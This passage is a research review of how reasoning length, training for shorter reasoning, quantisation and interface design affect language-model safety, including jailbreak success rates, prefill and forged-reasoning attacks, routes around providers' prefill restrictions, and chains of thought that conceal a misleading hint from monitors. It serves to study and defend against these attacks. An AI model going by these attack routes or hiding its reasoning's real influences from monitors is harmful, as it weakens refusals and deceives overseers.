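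Hiding the chain of thought does not help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided all the unsafe calls when it reasoned for 100 tokens and about 87% of them when it reasoned for 8,000. The models had no real tools, and the researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

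### Removing, shortening and forcing thought

Jiang and colleagues had found much larger effects on harmful requests in February 2025, when they changed the reasoning of six distilled DeepSeek-R1 models using three methods. ZeroThink gives the model an empty reasoning section, so it has to answer at once. LessThink supplies one short, finished thought that the request needs little consideration. MoreThink is a form of budget forcing that replaces the end marker, optionally adding a word such as "Wait". It stops after 10 replacements or when the reasoning reaches 10,000 tokens.

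The table shows the share of responses from two of the models, R1-7B and R1-70B, that Llama-Guard labelled safe. R1-7B is the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and R1-70B is a larger model based on Llama.

| Reasoning | R1-7B, StrongREJECT | R1-7B, WildJailbreak | R1-70B, StrongREJECT | R1-70B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.4% | 49.6% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| None (ZeroThink) | 99.7% | 89.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
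| Brief (LessThink) | 94.2% | 64.0% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Forced long (MoreThink) | 42.2% | 52.0% | 86.9% | 73.6% |

The models were least safe at their normal reasoning length, and both shorter and longer reasoning improved their scores. If length alone determined safety, intermediate lengths would have to be the most dangerous. MoreThink's gain on StrongREJECT was small in R1-7B, at 5.8 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent. The gain was much larger in R1-70B.

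All three methods control length by inserting text into the model's reasoning, so they are also forms of reasoning injection. Inserting "Wait" may make a model reconsider a harmful plan, which could improve safety even if the reasoning didn't get longer. LessThink's effect is harder to explain by the content of the inserted thought, which favours answering the request. But that thought is also a complete chain that the model didn't write, and Brůna and colleagues found that injecting a complete chain can leave refusals intact.

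The scoring exaggerates the benefit of removing the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues judged the chain and the answer together, so a response with harmful reasoning could count as unsafe even if the model then refused. When they judged the two parts separately for all the R1 models at their default length, 63.5% of StrongREJECT responses had a safe answer, including 22.4% that had unsafe reasoning. With ZeroThink, at least 95% of answers were safe for each of the six distilled models, so removing the reasoning did make the answers safer.

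*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a later experiment that lowered the reasoning limit in smaller steps, from 1,024 tokens to fewer than 10, on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell fairly steadily as the limit shrank and was lowest with no reasoning. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high between 1,024 and 32 tokens and dropped sharply only near zero. This may be one reason Wu and colleagues saw so little change in refusals, since none of their budgets was below 100 tokens.

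Removing the reasoning with LessThink reduced accuracy on visual mathematics problems by 15% and 17.6% in two models that reason about images, according to *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026).

### A limit on the whole output

A developer can also limit the total number of tokens in a model's reasoning and answer. In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 limits of 256, 512 and 8,000 tokens and made it begin with reasoning. They drew their prompts from a collection of more than 100,000 that covered many known types of attack.

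Shorter outputs had lower safety scores overall, but the effect depended on the attack. Scores rose with length for ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters, and for prompts that claim to come from a developer. Scores fell beyond 512 tokens for requests written in code and for attacks that use several languages. Li, Li and colleagues propose detecting the type of attack and then choosing a suitable length limit.

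The design makes these differences hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 often reasons for more than 256 tokens, so the shortest limit may cut it off before it answers. The judge would then score unfinished reasoning in one condition and a complete response in another. The researchers found that reasoning made up a smaller share of the output at higher limits and concluded that the model was shifting towards direct answers. The same pattern would appear if the model behaved identically each time but ran out of room for its answer at the lower limits.

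Too little room to reason could also explain the results for coded requests. The model has to decode such a request before it can do anything harmful, much as o1-mini needed some compute before it could multiply its answers by seven. A higher score at 512 tokens may mean only that the model had not finished decoding the request.

The safety scores came from a judge made by HydroX AI, where the researchers worked. They report no comparison of its scores with human ratings, and they present the results as charts without error estimates.

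The paper ends with equations for how safety depends on length. One adds the output length, the share of reasoning and the model's "optimized policy", each multiplied by a coefficient that the researchers never estimate from their data. They rearrange the equation into an inequality and say it "confirms" that reinforcement learning compensates for the smaller share of reasoning. Their experiment could not test this, because it used one fixed model and no reinforcement learning.

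### Changing length without adding words

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, avoided several of these problems. To shorten the reasoning, they cut each chain at a fraction of its natural length and made the model answer. To extend it, they blocked the end marker without adding a word such as "Wait", so the model had to generate another token and continue. They judged only the final answer, and used 2,885 harmless prompts as well as 2,500 harmful ones. The harmless prompts show whether a model has become better at recognising harm or just refuses more prompts of every kind.

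With more reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning generally complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Forcing any of the four models to continue past its natural stopping point changed little. This makes it more likely that the gains from MoreThink came at least partly from the inserted words, though the two experiments used different models and prompts.

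Blocking the end marker may lead a model that has finished thinking to fill the extra space with repetition, which is a poor substitute for reasoning it would have written without the block. Cutting a chain short is also a problem because it leaves a thought unfinished, as it did for Wu and colleagues.

Ri and colleagues offer a reason why the later part of a chain matters so little. They sampled eight answers after each shortened chain and measured disagreement as

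4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of answers that refused. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a chain after which 5% of answers refuse scores 0.19.

They also trained a classifier on the model's hidden state at the first reasoning token. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. By contrast, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b decided gradually, but they had selected prompts whose outcome varied. Most prompts may be easy enough that the model needs little reasoning to decide.

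### Why the direction differs between models

Many of the studies that found reasoning improved safety used general attacks, while many of those that found it reduced safety used attacks aimed at reasoning. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that this difference may explain the conflicting results. The difference does not explain the results of Jiang and colleagues, who found that reasoning made the models less safe even on plainly worded StrongREJECT requests with no attack.

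What a model learned to do while reasoning seems a better explanation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies, and it refused more when it reasoned for longer. Gpt-oss-120b complied far more often when Struppek and colleagues emptied its reasoning. An o1 chain of thought that Zaremba and colleagues reproduce also begins with the need to follow OpenAI's policies. The distilled DeepSeek models learned to reason without documented safety training, and their reasoning seems mostly to help them carry out the request.

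No experiment has isolated this factor, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. *RAPO* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that a larger share of tokens concerned safety in chains that led to refusals than in chains that led to compliance, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. But a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety, so the decision may cause the difference.

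The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the task. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines details scattered through a long text. As reasoning effort increased, the share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then to 76%, while failures to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 21.7% and then to 13.0%. Extra reasoning has less to contribute when a request is blunt, because the model doesn't have to infer the harm.

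Evidence from recent commercial models is limited. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives figures from Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, prompt injections succeeded 0.5% of the time when thinking was on and never succeeded in 129 test environments when it was off. The safeguards stopped nearly every attack, so the difference is too small to show that thinking made the agent less safe. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that models that choose actions without reasoning first are vulnerable to false claims planted in web pages, so turning reasoning off is not always safe for an agent.

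### Compliance and detail as separate effects

Most of these experiments measured how often a model complied, which leaves out how useful its answer was to the attacker. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning pushes these two things in opposite directions. In simplified form, their model is

expected harm = V × D

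Here V is the dangerous share of what the model would write in response to an attack, and D is the average harm of that dangerous material, which increases with its detail.

Lu and colleagues assume that with each step of reasoning the model rules out some content it had considered acceptable. Suppose that a is the probability of dangerous content and b is the probability of all the content it would accept, so V = a / b. If a step removes Δa from the first and Δb from the second, the new value is

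V′ = (a − Δa) / (b − Δb)

This is lower than V whenever Δa / Δb is greater than a / b, that is, when the removed content is more dangerous on average than the content as a whole. For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 1, V is 20%. If the model then rules out content with a total probability of 0.2, half of it dangerous, V falls to 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%. If the reasoning also made the remaining dangerous material twice as harmful, the expected harm would still rise by a quarter.

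The first effect follows largely from the proof's assumption that content can move from acceptable to unacceptable but never back. In practice, a model can also reason its way into accepting a request, as happened in the experiments with forged reasoning.

To test the theory, Lu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models: o1-preview with GPT-4o, QwQ-32B-Preview with Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They tested each pair with four attacks on AdvBench requests. The reasoning model responded less often in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though the difference was below 3 percentage points in seven of them. In the remaining comparison, QwQ responded to 68.2% of requests and Qwen to 7.8%.

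To test the second effect, judges compared pairs of responses and chose the one that was more harmful and specific. Human judges chose o1-preview's responses over GPT-4o's by a ratio of 1.73, or about 63% of the time if draws count as half. The ratio for QwQ was 1.06, close to even. Three language models also served as judges. Their ratios were mostly above 1, but one model's ratio for QwQ was 0.77, and the ratios for DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 1.01 to 1.67. Reasoning models may therefore give more detailed harmful answers, but only the result for o1-preview is consistent across judges.

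These pairs also differ in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Lu and colleagues tried a cleaner test by asking the same model to answer with and without step-by-step reasoning. The results for detail are unclear because values above 1 mean the model was more harmful without the reasoning according to the chart's caption, but more harmful with it according to the main text.

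The distinction still helps in comparing the length experiments. Wu and colleagues' refusal rates and Ri and colleagues' compliance rates come closer to measuring V than Zaremba and colleagues' StrongREJECT scores, which also reflect how specific and convincing an answer is and so combine both effects. Lu and colleagues' theory predicts that V should fall as any model reasons for longer. That prediction fits gpt-oss-20b but not the three models that complied more often in Ri and colleagues' tests.

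The length experiments did not separately measure how detailed the harmful answers were at each length. A higher effort setting could reduce compliance from, for example, 10% to 8% and still help an attacker who can try repeatedly, if the harmful answers the model still gives are more complete.

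## Experiments that train models to reason at a set or shorter length

Developers can also train a model to reason for a requested number of tokens, or to reason less, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods such as rewarding short reasoning, fine-tuning on shortened chains of thought, and prompting the model to be brief.

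Training changes the model's weights, so it can change how often the model refuses even when reasoning length stays the same. Comparing a model before and after training therefore mixes the effect of shorter reasoning with the training's other effects. Comparing two requested lengths in the same trained model avoids this problem, but few researchers have done it with harmful requests.

### Length-controlled policy optimisation

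Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, introduced a form of length-controlled training called length-controlled policy optimisation. They took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 40,000 mathematics problems. To each problem they added a sentence asking the model to think for a certain number of tokens, which they chose at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The reward for the first version, L1-Exact, was

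reward = correct − α × |requested length − actual length|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. The length covers the whole output, including the answer.

They trained L1-Exact further to produce L1-Max, which treats the requested length as an upper limit:

reward = correct × clip(α × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

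Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at any length. A correct answer gets 0.5 at exactly the limit and more if it is shorter. With the same α, it would get the full reward at about 1,700 tokens under the limit and 0 at about 1,700 over. Training therefore rewards L1-Exact for filling the requested length even on an easy problem, while it rewards L1-Max for stopping early.

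On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. The root-mean-square error was larger, at 18%, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out in the average but not in this measure. On other subjects, the average was off by 20–40%.

At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models solved about 20–25 percentage points more problems than the same base model did with budget forcing. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to budget forcing cutting the model off mid-reasoning, whereas L1 learns to fit its reasoning within the token limit. Neither reward depends on safety, and the training data contained only mathematics, so any change in refusals is a side effect.

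### Adding a safety reward

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, found that the 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model was less safe than other models of its size, which they attributed to its narrow training. To correct this, they trained L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters for another 300 steps on SafeChain, a safety dataset from Jiang and colleagues. They kept the length penalty but replaced the reward for correct answers with a reward for safe ones, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

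They then tested the models at requested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Safe@1 rose with the requested length in both models. Each model's weights were the same at every length, so a difference in training cannot explain the rise.

The training could still have created the trend. It rewarded the models for safe answers at every length, so they may have learned to use extra reasoning to consider safety. A model trained only on mathematics might not do this. Llama Guard 3 supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so if a model learned to write harmful text that this classifier labels safe, the test would miss it. Scores from a different judge, or from people, would show whether this happened.

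The test used one response to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests, so each response counts for 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 6 points.

### Quantisation

Balaji and colleagues also tested quantisation, which saves memory and time by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. They used GPTQ, a method that rounds the weights and adjusts for the resulting errors, to convert the safety-trained models from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

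At a requested length of 512 tokens, 4-bit quantisation cut Safe@1 from 40% to 10%, or from 24 safe responses to 6. This drop is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 8-bit versions lost 3–7 percentage points, or two to four responses, which could be due to chance. Quantising the original L1 model to 4 bits also greatly reduced its scores on science, law and mathematics questions, so the conversion probably damaged the model's general abilities.

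Quantising a model to 8 bits makes it generate tokens faster. On StrongREJECT, the smaller model's speed rose from 72 to 107 tokens per second. Balaji and colleagues conclude that a quantised model can make up for lost performance by reasoning for longer in the same time. Their example for the smaller model supports this only weakly, because the 8-bit version with 2,048 tokens was about as safe as the original with 1,024 but took 19 seconds instead of 15.

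Other 4-bit models may behave differently. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that do not reason before answering. When Kaya prefilled eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, versus 18.0% for the original. Without a prefill, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 WildJailbreak prompts, versus 45.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did the 8-bit version of any model.

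Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in random patterns, and the effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the actual rounding error reversed the effect on refusals. The outcome therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in each version, so a developer has to test each one. Conversion can also badly damage a model, as it did with Kaya's own GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B, which Kaya excluded. Similar damage may have contributed to the fall from 40% to 10%.

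### Ways of shortening the reasoning in Qwen3-8B

The broadest comparison of shortening methods comes from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*. They compared each shortened model with its own starting model, using the same prompts, settings and judges. For Qwen3-8B, they tested both L1 versions and three other methods:

- The concise instruction adds "Be concise." to the system prompt and leaves the weights alone.
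- TokenSkip removes less important tokens from the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues call it training-free, although Feng and colleagues list it as fine-tuning on shortened chains.
- The researchers' own variant uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. They chose pairs in which the better response was also the shorter one.

They measured safety with the 400 HarmBench requests, counting a response as a refusal if Llama Guard 3 labelled it safe. They also used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools, where a higher completion rate means a less safe model. The last two columns give the average reasoning length on HarmBench and its change from the original.

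| Method | HarmBench refusals | AgentHarm completion | Reasoning tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% | 682 | |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 553 | −19% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 505 | −26% |
| Concise instruction | 63.0% | 52.0% | 880 | +29% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 500 | −27% |
| DPO variant | 65.0% | 55.4% | 648 | −5% |

Both L1 versions lost at least 10 points on HarmBench, about three standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. The other methods lost between 3.5 and 5.8 points, less than two standard errors. The evidence from AgentHarm is weaker. L1-Exact's rise of 6.2 points is only slightly more than one standard error even if the 176 tasks are treated as independent, and they are variants of just 44 tasks.

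People agreed with Llama Guard 3 on 90% of a sample of 513 judgments, so judging errors alone are unlikely to explain L1's loss on HarmBench. Zeng and colleagues did not test harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so some of the loss could come from L1 refusing fewer requests of all kinds, harmless ones included.

A developer who checked only the model's other abilities could have missed the problem. L1-Exact's accuracy on questions in 29 languages rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, and its score for recognising when a text did not contain the answer to a question rose from 75.8% to 79.0%.

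The DPO variant shortened reasoning by 19.3% on two standard mathematics benchmarks with about the same accuracy, but its reasoning on AIME problems became slightly longer. On the harmful requests it shortened reasoning by only 5%, so its small safety loss there is not evidence that a 19% cut would be equally safe. Zeng and colleagues call the variant "alignment-aware", but they selected the training pairs for brevity and quality, not specifically for safety.

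### The efficiency score

To weigh safety against savings, Zeng and colleagues defined an efficiency score:

E = (A / A₀)² × (L₀ / L)^0.5

Here A is the shortened model's benchmark score and L is its average reasoning length. A₀ and L₀ are the same figures for the original model. A value above 1 is meant to indicate a net benefit. Squaring the first ratio makes a loss of performance count for more than an equal saving in length.

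For L1-Exact on HarmBench, the first part is (58.8 / 68.8)² ≈ 0.73. The reported score is 0.81, so the second part must be 0.81 / 0.73 ≈ 1.11. Squaring this gives L₀ / L ≈ 1.23, so the reasoning was about 19% shorter, which matches the fall from 682 tokens to 553.

The formula lets shorter reasoning make up for fewer refusals. Halving a model's reasoning multiplies its score by √2 ≈ 1.41, so the model could lose 16% of its refusals without lowering its score. In a version of QwQ-32B-Preview that another team had trained to reason less, the refusal rate fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, the same 10-point drop as L1-Exact's, but the reasoning was half as long and the efficiency score was 1.02. A developer who needs a certain level of safety should look at the refusal rate itself.

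### Training method or length

Shorter reasoning alone does not seem to explain the loss of safety. L1-Max and TokenSkip both cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning on HarmBench to about 500 tokens, but the model refused 58.0% of requests with L1-Max and 65.3% with TokenSkip. The instruction to be concise reduced refusals by 5.8 points even though the reasoning became longer.

Zeng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which refused 71.5% of the requests and averaged 1,378 reasoning tokens. Their DPO variant averaged 376 tokens and refused 82.2%. They also shortened the original model's reasoning by merging, which combines the weights of different models. Three merged versions had similar average lengths, between 438 and 442 tokens, but refused 75.2%, 64.0% and 62.0% of requests, depending on the merging method.

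These comparisons make it unlikely that length alone determines safety, but they do not rule out some effect of length, because each method also changed the model in other ways. The effect can also run in the other direction, from refusals to average length, because a model's reasoning may end soon after it reaches a refusal but continue when it is going to help.

L1 reduced safety only slightly in some other models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, L1-Exact shortened the reasoning by 14%, and the refusal rate fell from 30.5% to 29.0%. This model refused much less often to begin with, so it had less safety training to lose.

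Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the losses but tested neither. Training may overwrite weights that the model needs for refusal, or shorter reasoning may leave less room to consider whether a request is harmful. The first explanation fits L1 better, since TokenSkip shortened the reasoning by at least as much with smaller losses.

However, reinforcement learning on mathematics does not always weaken refusals. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models trained with rewards for correct mathematics or code, without a length target. On five collections of harmful requests, the models were at least as safe as before training.

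They also derived a limit on how much such training can change safety. They treat a response to a prompt as following one of several paths, where s is the probability that a path is safe and g the probability that it leads to a correct answer. Training makes the model favour each path in proportion to w = exp(g / β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They prove that

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

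with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's paths. If safety and correctness are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

This result does not explain why L1 lost safety. The bound applies to each prompt separately, and training on mathematics gives no reward for any response to a harmful request. All paths for such a request therefore have equal weight, and the theory predicts no change. The same is true of L1's length penalty, which also applied only to mathematics problems, yet L1-Exact's refusals fell by 10 points. The proof does not account for a model using the same parameters for every prompt, which means that training on one kind of prompt can affect its responses to another.

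Two more experiments would help separate the causes. Researchers could train Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics problems without the length penalty and see whether it still refused less. They could also ask L1-Exact to respond to the same harmful requests at several lengths. If it refused equally often at every length, the training would be the more likely cause.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

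Shorter reasoning may also be less useful to people who read it to check on a model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using three methods. They tested the first, L1-Exact, at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The second, ThinkPrune, cuts off responses at a fixed length during training, so a response that has not reached its answer gets no reward. The third, a group length penalty, compares several responses to the same problem and favours the shorter correct ones. This made 15 combinations of model and setting.

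The researchers first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the chain of thought reflects the way the model makes decisions. Other language models saw a question and the trained model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question. If a₀ is their accuracy without the chain of thought and a₁ their accuracy with it, the faithfulness score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the chain of thought raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement. After L1 training with 1,000 tokens requested, it raised accuracy from 65.0% to 72.4%, or 21% of the possible improvement.

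Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, mostly because the models answered less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can make it fully predictable. On one task, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After L1 training at 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic-range glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The model still treated glucose as the main factor in its chains of thought, but its answers no longer followed glucose as closely.

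The reduction in length was again a poor predictor of the damage to faithfulness. Across the 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length. For example, the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, yet the model's faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

If a model's refusals became less consistent along with its answers, an attacker who could retry a request would benefit. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test harmful requests, and Zeng and colleagues generated only one response to each harmful request, always choosing the most likely token, so neither experiment could detect less consistent refusals.

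The researchers then measured monitorability, which is whether a monitor reading only the chain of thought can tell that something influenced the answer. They used a score from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the monitor catches real influences without raising false alarms. In one test, the model learned about a user's views and could adjust its advice to match them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below the model it was trained from, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The short chains still tended to mention the user's views and connect the advice to them.

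The other test used medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 at 512 tokens, which lost more than 0.2 in all three models. In Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the chain of thought ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that gave the hinted answer, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds.

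Monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning was. Olmo3-7B trained with L1 wrote longer chains at 512 tokens than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 on the medical questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

In both tests the influence was an ordinary bias that the model had no particular reason to hide, so the results may not apply to an agent that is secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using a benchmark that gives agents hidden tasks, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably enough to evaluate.

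## Defences in the interface and during generation

On a hosted service, the provider's software assembles the tokens that the model reads, so the provider can keep outside text out of the model's own turn. This does not block text in a user message that imitates the model's reasoning. Developers can therefore also defend the model during generation by inserting protective text into the reasoning, editing the model's activations, or relying on the model to detect text it did not write.

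### Restricting what users can write

The simplest defence is to let only the model write its turn. Brůna and colleagues compared several providers' interfaces in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's interfaces ignored any assistant turn the user supplied and started a new response. Google had stopped accepting prefill in its native interface for Gemini 3, and some Claude models newer than Haiku 4.5 rejected it. None of these companies offered a field for editing the reasoning, although the DeepSeek service in the experiment did. The researchers reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026, so these rules may have changed.

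A restriction has to cover every route to the model. Brůna and colleagues warn that an interface kept for compatibility with other software can bring back a feature the provider removed elsewhere. One of their attacks used such a route, which is the closest they came to an adaptive test of these restrictions. They did not attack any OpenAI model. They also point out that other features, such as instructions about the answer's format or settings that make chosen tokens more likely, can influence how the answer begins.

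Blocking prefill does not verify who wrote the earlier turns. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include the whole conversation. If the user's software sends that conversation, the software could alter an earlier reply or block of reasoning that the service returned.

A provider can avoid this by storing the conversation on its own servers. It can also sign each block of reasoning before returning it:

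signature = f(secret key, reasoning, conversation)

Only the provider has the signing key. When the block comes back, the provider recomputes the signature and rejects the block if the two do not match. Encrypting the block would also stop the user from reading it. A valid signature shows that the service produced the text, but not that the text is safe. If the signature does not cover the conversation, someone could move a genuine block into a different conversation without invalidating the signature.

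None of these defences protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model also assembles its input and can leave out the checks. They also do not stop the attacks by Kuo et al. and Ye et al., which put imitated reasoning in ordinary user text.

Restrictions on prefill also make safety research harder. Evaluators use prefill to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself, such as partway through a harmful plan. Wang and colleagues could study only models whose interfaces allowed prefill.

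### Separate classifiers and developers' tests

A provider can also screen text with a separate classifier model. Citing guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, Brůna and colleagues recommend screening any supplied reasoning or answer text as well as the user's prompt. A classifier does not continue the text it reads, so a prefill cannot influence it the way it influences the main model. An attacker can still try to deceive the classifier, and running one adds cost.

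Anthropic uses such classifiers with Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses, and lists which harms they are and are not meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two newer models share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak test on Fable therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. If a safeguard blocks the response, the test does not show whether the model would have refused. Google's safety filter for the Gemini 3 family was off by default when Brůna and colleagues ran their tests, which may have contributed to the high success rates they found.

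Anthropic evaluates susceptibility to prefill, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but had a few minor regressions in its susceptibility to prefill and to harmful system prompts. A general improvement in safety therefore does not rule out a small loss of resistance to prefill.

The prefill and injection experiments described above did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the reported success rates may not apply to these models.

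### Thinking Intervention

A developer can use reasoning injection as a defence. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that adds or revises text while the model reasons, without retraining it. With x for the prompt and r for the reasoning so far, a function called intervene(x, r) runs before each new token. It returns either "no intervention" or a replacement r̃:

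- If it returns "no intervention", the model adds its next token to r as usual.
- If it returns r̃, this text replaces r, and the model continues from there.

The simplest version checks whether the reasoning so far ends with a chosen string and, if it does, adds a fixed sentence. The string could be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait". In the main experiments, the researchers added the sentence at the start of the reasoning. For safety, they used a short first-person statement that the model was a helpful, respectful and honest assistant.

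They tested this on XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Without the sentence, distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The sentence raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. On SORRY-Bench, the largest gain was 26.9 points.

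The share of harmless questions answered fell by less than 2 percentage points in the two larger models, or fewer than 5 of the 250 questions. It fell further in the smallest model.

The method worked best with safety instructions in the prompt. When the prompt told the 32-billion-parameter model to put safety before its other goals, adding the sentence brought its refusals of plainly worded harmful requests on XSTest to about 75%, and it answered about 95% of harmless questions. OpenAI's o3-mini refused nearly all of the harmful requests, although the researchers note that a separate monitor might have been responsible.

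A different inserted sentence helped models ignore instructions hidden in data. The 32-billion-parameter model ignored 34.8% of these instructions by default, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with the sentence in its reasoning, and 66.4% with both. Its score on the main task changed by less than 1 point.

Placing the safety sentence in the middle or at the end of the reasoning worked less well. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the first sentences often determine whether a distilled DeepSeek model refuses. Longer safety instructions increased refusals but also made the model turn down more harmless questions. Whether the sentence said "I" or "you" made little difference.

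To explain the results, the researchers compared maps of the model's attention. While reasoning, the model attended mostly to its own earlier reasoning and little to the prompt. It attended more to an inserted sentence than to a similar instruction in the prompt. This could plausibly explain the difference, but attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence changed the decision. A stronger test would be to block attention to the inserted sentence and check whether refusals fell.

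These tests used fixed requests that no attacker had adapted to the inserted sentence. The attacks by Ye and colleagues would be a natural next test, because their forged reasoning also includes instructions for judging the request. Most of the models had little safety training, although the researchers report a further gain in a model that already had some.

The method needs the same access to the reasoning as an attack. The researchers advise providers to consider carefully before offering this access publicly, since malicious users could insert text that weakens refusal instead.

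### Earlier ways of strengthening refusal

Other defences edit the model's activations or stop its output partway through. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, compared their own method with five of these:

- Refusal Vector adds a fixed refusal direction to the activations for every request.
- CAST does this only when the activations suggest that the request is harmful, and always with the same strength.
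- AlphaSteer learns an edit whose strength depends on the input and which should leave harmless requests almost unchanged.
- ADA-RK reinserts the tokens that open the model's turn, then checks whether the model starts to refuse. It looks for refusal phrases.
- ADA-LP reinserts the same tokens but uses a trained probe on the activations instead of looking for phrases.

Both versions of Any-Depth Alignment (ADA) repeat the check every 25 tokens and stop the response at the first sign of refusal. Qi and colleagues observed that refusal training acts mainly at the start of a response, and ADA uses this by giving the model a new start partway through.

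### What J-Anchor detects and changes

Yang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to study what happens inside a model as it processes a prefill. The lens estimates how a change in a hidden state would affect the model's final hidden state, then translates the result into words from the vocabulary. They used it to track a refusal signal, linked to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, linked to words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

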